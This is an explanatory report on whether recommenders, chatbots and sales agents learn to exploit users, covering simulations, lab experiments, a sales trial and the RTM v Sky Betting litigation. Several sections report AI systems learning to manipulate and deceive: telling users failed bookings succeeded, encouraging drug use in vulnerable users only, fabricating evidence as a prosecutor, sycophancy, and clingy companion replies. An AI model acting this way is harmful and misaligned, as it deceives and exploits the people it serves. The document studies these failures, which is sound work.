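The reward can also give a recommender a longer horizon. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker that gives more weight to the kinds of engagement that predicted good long-term outcomes in past data. Netflix's recommender optimises signals such as plays and thumbs as stand-ins for long-term retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). The weights give the ranker information about long-term outcomes even though it does not plan. The stated aim is to favour members' satisfaction over quick clicks, and the weighting may well do that. But if a company weighted engagement by retention alone, and late-night sessions predicted retention,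 the same technique would reward whatever prolonged those sessions.

### A recommender that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a learner that does plan. Such a learner can learn a policy of changing the user so that later reward is easier to obtain, which they call user tampering. They argue that most designs for long-horizon recommenders allow this because those designs record clicks but not the opinions behind them. Two students may click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because politics interests her and the other because his friends are in the photographs. The system records the same clicks for both, although they will respond differently to an article about national politics. The causal diagram should include these hidden interests, which recommendations can change.

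Their criterion for actual tampering compares the policy the system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system exploits user tampering. Like the functional accounts of intention, this criterion requires no claim about what the system wants. However, a world without that effect exists only in simulation, so an investigator of a deployed system can only approximate the comparison.

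In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five kinds of user. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side raises their chance of later clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people. They used ordinary Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy, and rewarded it for clicks. The system's only inputs were how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked on.

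The learned policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist articles and articles from one side, which helped identify the user. During the second quarter, it mainly showed partisan users articles from the side they opposed, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed them articles from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. Centrist users had no such weakness in the simulation, and the system showed them centrist articles. The same strategy emerged when the researchers introduced four kinds of user that had not appeared in training.

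A rough calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. A strong-left user has a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing article, compared with 40% for a left-wing one, so showing seven or eight right-wing articles loses the system about two clicks. If those articles raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to the 75% limit, the remaining 15 left-wing articles bring about five extra clicks.

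Yet a much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had the best record, did about as well. A company could have had similar engagement with far less polarisation, but repeated training kept producing the policy that tampered. The researchers take this as a sign that the unsafe policy is a likely outcome of training and not a fluke. The cruder policy's performance also suggests that a business may sometimes lose little by giving up tampering.

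### When the user learns as well

A user can slide into a harmful condition even if the recommender never plans for it. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, model a user who is a reinforcement learner too. The simulated user values each action by a mixture of planning and habit:

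$$Q = \beta\, Q_{\text{planning}} + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{habit}}$$

A low $\beta$ describes someone who mostly repeats what has felt good before. The user can pursue their own well-being, wait, or use social media. A short session can turn into a long one (with 50% probability in one example), and long sessions lead to penalties later.

The recommender is a bandit algorithm that does not plan for the user's future. It gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user declines. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each setting and classified the user's behaviour every 200 steps. They used "addicted" to mean that the user chose short-term rewards too often, not as a clinical diagnosis.

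When the recommender maximised only engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform and took up healthier behaviour. Few users in either group settled into moderate use. The harm therefore depended on the user's susceptibility as well as the reward.

The researchers then added a second module, which earned a point when the user stayed away and lost one when the user stayed on for a long time. This reduced addiction, but over time many users abandoned the platform, which a business would be unlikely to accept. In the most successful version, both modules learned from every interaction. Addiction fell substantially in all groups, and more users settled into moderate use. The result held with sixteen content types instead of four. The paper gives no percentages for these outcomes, so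 it is hard to judge how large the improvement was.

*Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier model from the same group, suggests that addiction depends heavily on what the user can foresee. When the researchers made the healthy state impossible to reach, so that users never discovered it, many more became addicted. However, the model counted anyone who failed to find the best policy as addicted, so the result follows partly from that definition.

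### The objection that these are toys

All of these simulated users follow rules that researchers wrote. If the rules allow a recommender to gain by changing users, a capable learner will discover this, but its success is no evidence that real people work that way. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) criticises simulation research on recommenders more broadly, arguing that the methods vary so much, and are described so poorly, that the results are hard to generalise or repeat.

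A different assumption about users can reverse the result. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), an opinion runs from −1 to 1, and a platform keeps showing articles at position $u_0$ to a person who starts at $x_0$. Someone who clicks on everything ends up at

$$\eta x_0 + (1-\eta) u_0$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly the person holds on to the original opinion. With $x_0 = -1$, $u_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.4$, a firm opponent ends up mildly in favour, at 0.2. But someone who gradually uses the platform less ends up back at −1. The platform is the same in both cases, and only the user's behaviour differs.

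The objection is right about the simulations' limits. They show that standard training methods learn to gain reward by changing the user's later state when this is possible, but not how often it is possible or how much reward it adds. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that their environment is highly abstract and ask for longer sessions, more complex users and effects that match those measured in real people. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewards simulated recommenders for shifting political beliefs, but does not claim that such manipulation is happening or is possible with current systems.

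The argument holds outside a simulation only if recommendations change a person's later state, and an experiment with real users on X provides partial evidence that they do. The experiment, which *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) summarises, reordered the feeds of 1,256 participants. Those who saw fewer posts with anti-democratic content reported less anger and sadness, while those who saw more reported stronger negative emotions. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports reductions of 4.65 points for anger and 3.28 for sadness on its survey scale, with no significant change in excitement or calm. So ranking can affect mood, though the effect was temporary and researchers chose the order, not a learning system.

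In a second field experiment, the recommender did learn from the change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and increased engagement persisted for weeks after the campaign. According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned from the campaign that they liked it, and went on to recommend more.

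As in the invented shop, a change in what the system showed kept people up later, and the system then learned to keep that change. But Luo and colleagues interpret this as the system discovering a taste users already had, and nothing in their result suggests that the platform earned more because its users were tired.

A decisive experiment would randomly assign customers to a long-horizon learner or to the same learner with $\gamma = 0$, and keep them there for many visits. At each visit, researchers would ask customers how tired or distressed they were and record what they bought, then ask later whether they regretted it. User tampering like that in the shop would make the first group tired more often, and its extra sales would be concentrated in those visits. If the two groups reported the same moods, or if the first group's extra sales came from offers that people remained glad of, that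 would count against tampering.

In the shop, such a test would need about 55 customers per group, each asked once, to detect the effect of tampering, which doubles the share of tired visits from 25% to 50%. This figure comes from the earlier formula and assumes that customers answer accurately. Detecting the accompanying rise in sales takes about 160,000 visits per group, so a company that watches only its sales could miss a large change in its customers' condition.

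Large platforms have enough users for such a trial. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment in which Netflix altered recommendations at random for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. Access and time are harder to get. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that online experiments tend to be short and subject to platforms' policies. It is also ethically difficult to assign people to a system in order to test whether it might learn to exhaust them. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by studying long-horizon learners that companies already run, and by stopping the trial if people's reported condition worsened.

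## Experiments in which exploitation was learned without instruction

Researchers can study this without experimenting on a shop's customers by giving a system a narrow reward in a laboratory game, or in conversations with simulated people, and seeing what it learns. Four such experiments are relevant, though none took place in a working shop that used a fatigue score as a feature. In some, the researchers chose the behaviour they wanted, and the system only had to find a way to produce it.

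### Steering people in simple games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained systems to steer people's choices and tested them on volunteers recruited online. They first fitted a small neural network to records of people playing a game, so that it predicted each person's next move from earlier moves and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the "adversary", to influence the first, which stood in for a human player. When a real person played, the first network received each move as it happened and passed the adversary its internal state, a running summary of the person's history.

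In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, saw a smiling or a sad face after each choice, and earned a cent for each smiling face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, but over the whole game it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It received its own reward whenever the player picked the square that the researchers had designated as the target. The 157 people in the test picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% we might expect when both squares offer equal rewards.

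Simulations suggest that the adversary let players win several times on the target at the start, then assigned the other square's rewards when they were unlikely to choose it. Some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it. These tactics were specific to people. An adversary trained on a simple learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time, but steered the network that imitated human players there only 58% of the time.

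A learner can therefore infer when a person is easiest to influence from that person's recent behaviour alone. The result does not show that a learner would steer people without being told to, because the researchers had set steering as its goal.

The second game tested a version of the adversary that received no information about the player. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 trials, and its objective was to cause mistakes. Its inputs were the current trial number and how many symbols of each kind it had already used. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

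The adversary had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, where people in the training data were more likely to press the bar by mistake. Dezfouli and colleagues did not measure fatigue, and boredom or habit could also explain the late errors. But the trial number was a clue to when people tend to make mistakes, like the hour of the visit in the invented shop, and the adversary used it without observing anyone.

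The adversary with access to the person's inferred state shifted choices by 20 percentage points, and the one without it caused 23% more errors. These results come from different games with different goals, so comparing them doesn't show how much that access helped. To measure that, both versions would have to play the same game. The second result does show that a system can take some advantage of people without tracking their state, if their lapses depend on something as simple as elapsed time.

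The reward in the third game is the closest to a conversion reward. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and decided how many to hand over. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary returned nothing, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Its reward was simply what it kept:

$$\text{reward} = 3 \times \text{investment} - \text{repayment}$$

Someone who hands over all 20 units, which are then tripled to 60, gets 30 back if the adversary returns half but only 15 if it returns a quarter. The adversary learned to repay generously in the early rounds, sometimes returning as much as 75% to people who had invested very little, then to cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it and return nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than it would have by repaying at random. When the researchers rewarded the same kind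 of system for ending with equal earnings, it repaid more and the gap in earnings narrowed.

The first of these systems learned to win people's trust and then abuse it without being told to. It gave up money early to leave people in a state that earned it more later, much as the simulated recommenders did when they tampered with their users. This experiment used real people and real money, at one cent per unit. However, trust in a partner is not a mood, and the only thing the adversary could gain in the game was the players' money.

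### A vulnerable two per cent

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied chatbots that learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Companies are interested in this training because users supply the ratings for free. A thumbs-up resembles a conversion in that the user gives it on the spot, and it still counts if they regret it later.

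The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users rated its replies. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model.

In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and said they wanted to give in. In another, users asked for a flight or similar booking, but the booking software returned an error they could not see. In a third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.

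At first, harmful replies could earn high ratings from every simulated user. The starting model behaved well in almost all settings and could find better-rated replies only through random variation in its own output. But within a few rounds it had begun to encourage drug use and to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of booking, which avoided reporting the error. It also learned to leave out the harms of smoking when users were considering a first cigarette.

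People discussing addiction are unlikely to all reward encouragement, so the researchers changed the therapy setting to make most users approve of sound advice and a small share approve of encouragement. Each conversation began with a short background on the user, written by another language model. It implied that users in the small group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising the others properly.

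The model learned the cue in much the same way as a bandit learns a weight on late hours. By chance, some of its replies were slightly more encouraging than others. Users described as gullible approved of those replies, and the others disapproved. The model read each user's description before replying, so each update changed how likely it was to encourage users with that description. Out of 100 users, a model that treats everyone alike can please at most 98, while one that separates the two groups can please all 100. Training on approval therefore pushes the model to separate them.

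Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the model was not told that these users were gullible, and that the exact difference between the backgrounds did not matter. The model could use any difference in the text that correlated with ratings as the proxy. The same kind of harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original model.

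Of the four, this experiment shows most clearly that a system can learn to single out vulnerable people without being asked to. The researchers rewarded approval, and the model learned whom to treat differently and how. But they also wrote the rule that made vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, without measuring how many there are. Gullibility is also a lasting trait, so this model fails the state test for exploiting emotional states. However, the training method does not depend on how long a condition lasts. If sleepless users rewarded different replies, a note that the user had not slept would presumably work as a cue.

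The models mostly passed standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Even when all simulated users had rewarded harmful replies, the scores often did not change. When only 2% of users had rewarded them, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The tests use general prompts without the user backgrounds that the model had learned to respond to, so they mostly measured how it behaved with other users. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Attackers normally plant backdoors on purpose, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings, and nobody had a record of the trigger.

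Reading the model's stated reasons would not have helped much either. The researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad and compared its notes on the same user with and without the signs of vulnerability. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the situation. In some notes, it openly argued for deceiving the user for the user's own good. The notes may not reflect what determines a reply, but an investigator who searched them for a plan to exploit anyone would usually have found expressions of concern.

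### Sales pitches and courtroom speeches

A reward can also encourage deception in a system that has no information about the individual customer. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Twenty simulated shoppers, each with a different biography, compared two pitches for the same product and chose one. Training then reinforced the pitch that most of them chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' stated reasons. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful.

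According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. But the two figures come from different training runs, and the 6.3% is an advantage in head-to-head contests between pitches, where a 50% win rate is a tie.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
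| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The run with the 6.3-point advantage had only 5.7% more misleading pitches. The 14.0% increase came from the other Llama run and amounts to about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23 on the 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more than half in one run, but it won hardly any more contests, so it is doubtful that deception sold the products.

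The falsehoods were typically minor. For example, one trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description did not mention its material. El and Zou found stronger evidence when they also trained models to win over simulated voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they examined. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. The exception was Llama's posts, which became more accurate.

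The models saw the product description but nothing about the shopper, so they could learn what works on a whole audience but not which shoppers were tired or gullible. The experiment suggests that rewarding models for winning customers can make them less likely to follow an instruction to be truthful, but it offers no evidence about whether they would learn to target vulnerable shoppers.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect in a setting where falsehoods are easier to count. They used 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model played the prosecutor and sent three messages to a second model, the juror, which could not see the list. After each message the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was

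$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's belief at the start, $\mu_3$ is its belief after the third message, and $r_f$ is a small bonus for using the correct format. The reward did not depend on whether the evidence was real, although the basic instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

With a stubborn juror, who began at a 10% chance of conviction, the models invented about one claim per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The smaller model raised the juror's belief in guilt by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards, which left the juror almost certain of guilt. The models also fabricated claims more often in conversations unlike the training cases, including one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.

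False claims were among the tactics most strongly associated with the juror changing its mind, but logical argument was associated with it too. Both earned the same reward, so a prosecutor could improve its score honestly or dishonestly, and training reinforced whichever methods it happened to find. In a real shop, some false claims would eventually cost the seller money through refunds, but this juror never learned that it had been misled.

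The prosecutors fabricated claims in a larger share of cases when the juror was harder to persuade. After training, the smaller model invented at least one claim in 73% of cases with a neutral juror, who began at a 50% chance of conviction, and in nearly all cases with a stubborn one. Wei and colleagues trained a separate prosecutor for each kind of juror, so this does not show that a single system identified stubborn listeners and lied to them more. The pattern also differs from that in the invented shop, where the pressure went to the people who resisted least.

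The researchers showed the models their invented claims and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same false claims as true than earlier versions did, especially when asked in the role of prosecutor. Training had made the models more likely to invent evidence and worse at recognising that they had invented it, so some of the fabrications may not have been lies in the ordinary sense.

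### Customers who never walk away

The chatbots, sales pitches and prosecutors all learned from simulated people, who may be too easy to sell to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested this on 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them eventually paid.

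At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next reply. A second model then sorted the real and simulated replies into stages, from resisting the offer to deciding to buy. The simulator imitated eventual buyers well. But among people who never bought, 25.1% of the real replies were resistant, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, and 21.9% of the real replies seemed to show someone considering the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much it cost.

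The error was largest after the agent applied some pressure. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real replies and 75.2% of simulated replies were in the considering stage. When the agent pushed to close the sale, 18.9% of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the share considering a purchase was nearly the same in both groups.

A learner trained on such a simulator could learn to pressure customers even though real customers would have discouraged it. Suppose a gentler approach would get 60% of customers, real or simulated, to consider buying. Since the pitch gets 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones to do so, the learner would come to prefer the gentler approach if trained on real customers, but the pitch if trained on simulated ones. Chen did not train an agent this way, so the harm to training is inferred from the replies. The evidence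 also comes from one service, in a culture where people often refuse indirectly, and a language model judged every reply.

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient did not solve the problem. It made simulated buyers and non-buyers alike more resistant, so the simulation matched real non-buyers more closely but underestimated the interest of real buyers.

This weakens the earlier experiments to different degrees. Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, so an overly agreeable simulator matters less to their finding that a model can locate such users. It matters more to Wei and colleagues, whose result depends on how readily the juror believed what it was told. El and Zou tested one of their models on people. Participants preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same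 as the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. But participants had to choose one of the two descriptions, so the test could not identify customers who would have bought nothing.

A company that trains its sales agent on simulated customers may release one that pressures people, even though pressure loses sales. Most customers would leave, but anyone too tired to argue might still buy. If the company keeps training the agent on live sales, the agent could learn from refusals not to pressure customers in general, while also learning which customers don't refuse.

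### A trial on real buyers

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 live websites from May to September 2026. The sites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no chatbot, a chatbot built on a leading general-purpose model, or Javo, which most of them got. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review or study registration. Its figures also need some caution because the plan allows Javo to fall up to 10% short of human sales staff, while the results cite a limit of 7%.

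Javo's training used a signal close to a conversion reward. The company took pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in real commercial conversations, and trained the model to prefer the reply that preceded progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, over the one after which the customer stalled or left. This could in principle teach a model to press people whose messages suggest that they will give in. But the company also trained the model on examples that ruled out invented discounts and unsupported claims, and filtered what it could say about prices and policies. The trial therefore cannot isolate the effect of the sales signal.

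On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than without a chatbot (confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% without a chatbot, and cancellations and complaints were also slightly lower with Javo. Human auditors found false scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity in 0.01% of the replies they checked.

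The return figures are some evidence against widespread regret. Conversion rose by 8.0%, which would turn 100 orders into 108. At the observed return rates, returns would rise only from 4.1 to 4.3, so the eight extra orders would be returned no more often than the rest. Even if the overall return rate had risen by half a percentage point, the trial's limit, only about one in nine of the extra orders would have been returned.

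The overall return rate could stay within that limit even if a minority of buyers were harmed. If tired visitors placed a tenth of the orders and their return rate doubled, the overall rate would rise from 4.1% to only about 4.5%. The planned comparisons between groups included industry, device, language and whether the visitor was new, but not the time of day or the visitor's mood. The trial also had no survey of whether buyers regretted their purchases, and it ended too early to measure repeat custom or complaints about subscriptions that renew after a year.

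The trial also did not test whether a system learns to exploit people while it is selling to them. The company froze the model a week before the start, so nothing that visitors did could change its behaviour. A shop could test this by retraining the same chatbot every night on the day's sales. As a first check, it could use the order times already in its records to see whether customers return the extra orders placed after midnight more often than those placed at noon.

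## What courts and regulators have found in deployed systems

Companies rarely publish records that would show whether their systems exploit customers, so outsiders learn about those systems mainly from lawsuits, regulators, leaked documents and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong. One of the most detailed public records comes from a compulsive gambler's lawsuit against his bookmaker.

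### The gambler and the bookmaker

A man whom the English courts call RTM to protect his identity gambled compulsively with Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG), an online betting company. His lawsuit concerns the last two years of this gambling problem, which he had overcome by early 2019. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* puts his reported losses at more than £45,000 over ten years.

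RTM asked SBG and other companies for the data they held on him, and more emerged during the lawsuit. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, SBG kept around 500 behavioural data points on each customer at any one time and continuously updated them. RTM's lawyers said these included a customer's favourite time of day to gamble.

SBG's marketing team used the data to group customers and build propensity models, which predict what a customer is likely to do next. One model estimated whether someone who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so the team could find people likely to respond to encouragement. Another predicted whether a bingo player would try side games. The company could also flag customers with abnormally high activity on a particular game and improve its offers to them. RTM received emails with bonuses, invitations to try new products and reminders of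 how much he could have won.

The High Court described "something of a continuous feedback loop", in which the marketing team at Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) used customers' responses to monitor its campaigns. In such a loop, a compulsive gambler who keeps responding to marketing emails looks like a success. SBG's witnesses accepted that some of the customers its marketers found most attractive might also be those most at risk of harm.

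SBG had a safeguard that stopped marketing to customers it judged to be at high risk, but it never stopped the marketing to RTM. The judge found that SBG had set the financial triggers too high for a man of modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Meanwhile, the marketing models had identified him as a "high-value" customer.

This behaviour was partly learned, because customers' past bets shaped the models' predictions, and partly designed, because people at SBG chose what to predict and how to use the results. In the invented shop, the learner itself selected who saw the pressure offer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated SBG separately over advertising cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a browser. It reprimanded the company in September 2024 but found no evidence that SBG had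 deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

It is less clear that SBG had an exploitative policy in the strict sense. RTM's compulsion lasted for years, so SBG would have had to target something more temporary to meet the state test, for instance by sending him an offer because he had just lost money or was up late. The published accounts of the evidence do not establish that SBG did this.

### The High Court looks at the gambler's state of mind

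RTM did not have to prove that SBG meant to exploit him. UK law requires consent for marketing emails of this kind and for cookies, and SBG also relied on consent to justify its profiling. The law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what the person wants.

When RTM joined SBG in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice. SBG began sending him marketing that July. Its records showed that he had opted in two days earlier, which he did not remember doing. SBG asked its customers to agree again in 2018, and its records showed that he ticked every box and left his marketing preferences unchanged. He said that he had not read the privacy notice and that, if he ticked the boxes, he did it to make the material go away.

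In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that RTM had not validly consented. She considered what he had understood and wanted, whether any gaps in his understanding were his own free choice, such as deciding not to read a privacy notice, and how well SBG could prove his consent. She accepted that the 2018 process gave SBG a reasonably robust basis for assuming that customers who ticked the boxes had made a choice. But RTM ticked them out of the same craving that drove his gambling, and she concluded, on what she called possibly "a fine balance", that he had not agreed freely enough.

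The court's reasoning did not depend on SBG's intentions. Even a company with excellent procedures and no idea that a customer was addicted could have lost on the same grounds. The court based its decision on the customer's weakened judgement when agreeing to data use and marketing, rather than when placing bets.

The judge called the profiling "parasitic", a word that headlines quoted, to make a legal point. The profiling had no purpose for RTM apart from the marketing, so it could not be lawful if the marketing was not.

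### The Court of Appeal looks at the tick

The Court of Appeal overturned the decision in April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby held, with the agreement of the other two judges, that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something to signal agreement, typically ticking a box, and that this signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts judge those qualities from the dealings between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship, not from what was in the customer's mind or whether an addiction had impaired the customer's ability to choose.

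Warby relied partly on the law's definition of consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, which makes consent something a person does. He found the same approach in European cases. In one, a lottery website had ticked the consent box in advance. Without asking what any particular player had been thinking, the court held that leaving the tick in place was not active agreement.

He also made the practical argument that if a hidden addiction could invalidate consent, no company could ever be sure it was obeying the law, however well it designed its procedures. The same problem would arise outside gambling, for sellers of alcohol and for any business whose customer ticked a box because someone was blackmailing them.

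SBG and the ICO had suggested a middle way, under which a customer's vulnerability could count against consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this argument, and the Court of Appeal rejected it. Courts would have had to determine how impaired the customer was and what the company knew, and the company might have had to prove negatives, such as that it could not have known of an addiction.

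If a website with a conversion-optimised recommender asks for consent properly, a tick from an exhausted customer at 1 a.m. is as valid as one from the same customer at noon.

The appeal also corrected the High Court's treatment of cookies as part of the personalised marketing that RTM complained about. There was no evidence that SBG had used information from cookies for that marketing. It built customers' profiles mainly from their transactions, so a gambler who refused every cookie would still have supplied most of the data for a profile by betting.

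### What a company should have known

The appeal did not settle whether SBG had treated RTM fairly. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly as well as lawfully. Warby suggested a future claimant might argue that processing was unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that something had compromised the person's ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's rules for protecting vulnerable people.

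These remarks do not bind later courts, and RTM had not argued his case this way. His complaints of unfairness concerned what SBG told customers in its privacy notices. But the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks the remarks may have made a different line of argument possible.

The words "should have known" could matter a great deal for learned policies. A manager may not know that a bandit has learned to show tired people the pressure offer, even though the company holds the estimates that would reveal it. If the fairness argument succeeded, not having checked those estimates would be a poor defence, but a claimant would still have to show what a reasonable company would have found.

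A company can sometimes use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so. SBG's lawyers had already conceded that a gambling company could not rely on that interest to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. But the High Court had made no finding that SBG had such grounds.

The Court of Appeal decided that at least part of the case must return to the High Court, where RTM's claims about unfairness and other breaches remain unresolved. Lopez (2026) writes in *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* that the ruling resolved whether consent has any subjective element. She is a partner at Wiggin, the law firm that acted for SBG.

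The UK Supreme Court may reopen that question. On 28 September 2026, it gave RTM permission to bring part of a further appeal. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, one about the nature of consent and two about the Court of Appeal's procedure, but does not specify which the permission covers. For now, the objective test is the law, and no court has decided what compensation, if any, SBG owes RTM.

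### A chatbot that learned to please

Companies sometimes discover a learned behaviour themselves. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the updated model was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

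OpenAI had not asked for this sycophancy. It had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Williams and colleagues had found the same weakness in user feedback in experiments with simulated users.

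OpenAI's checks before release looked good, including a trial on a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy.

This is strong evidence that a deployed system can learn to influence people's feelings without being told to. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company's account also doesn't establish that the model treated distressed users differently from cheerful ones. It may have agreed too readily with everyone, which would harm distressed users more than others.

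### Goodbyes and a leaked document

It can be much harder to tell whether a system learned a behaviour when only its output is visible. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six companion apps, which provide conversation with an artificial friend or partner, replied to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the companion, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

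In experiments with American adults, these tactics increased activity after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. Some of the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a reward that counted only the next few messages would favour replies that lose the company customers later.

Investigators cannot tell from the replies alone where the tactics came from. A developer could have told the model to play a clingy character, or the model could have learned to cling from training on long conversations or romantic fiction. An investigator would need the model's instructions and training records to distinguish between these explanations. One of the six apps, designed for well-being, used none of the tactics, so companion apps do not inevitably use them.

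*The Australian* (2017) reported on a leaked Facebook document from the same year, which two of the company's Australian executives had prepared for a bank. They claimed that Facebook could tell from posts, photographs and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "worthless", and they described how young people's emotions changed over the week. A recommender could exploit passing states like these, but the document contains little evidence of what Facebook's systems did.

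Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people expressed themselves, and had never been used to target adverts.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, gave a different account to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that Facebook had identified when teenagers felt worthless or helpless and had shared this with advertisers, so that a girl who deleted a selfie, for example, might then see an advert for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said her testimony was full of false claims.

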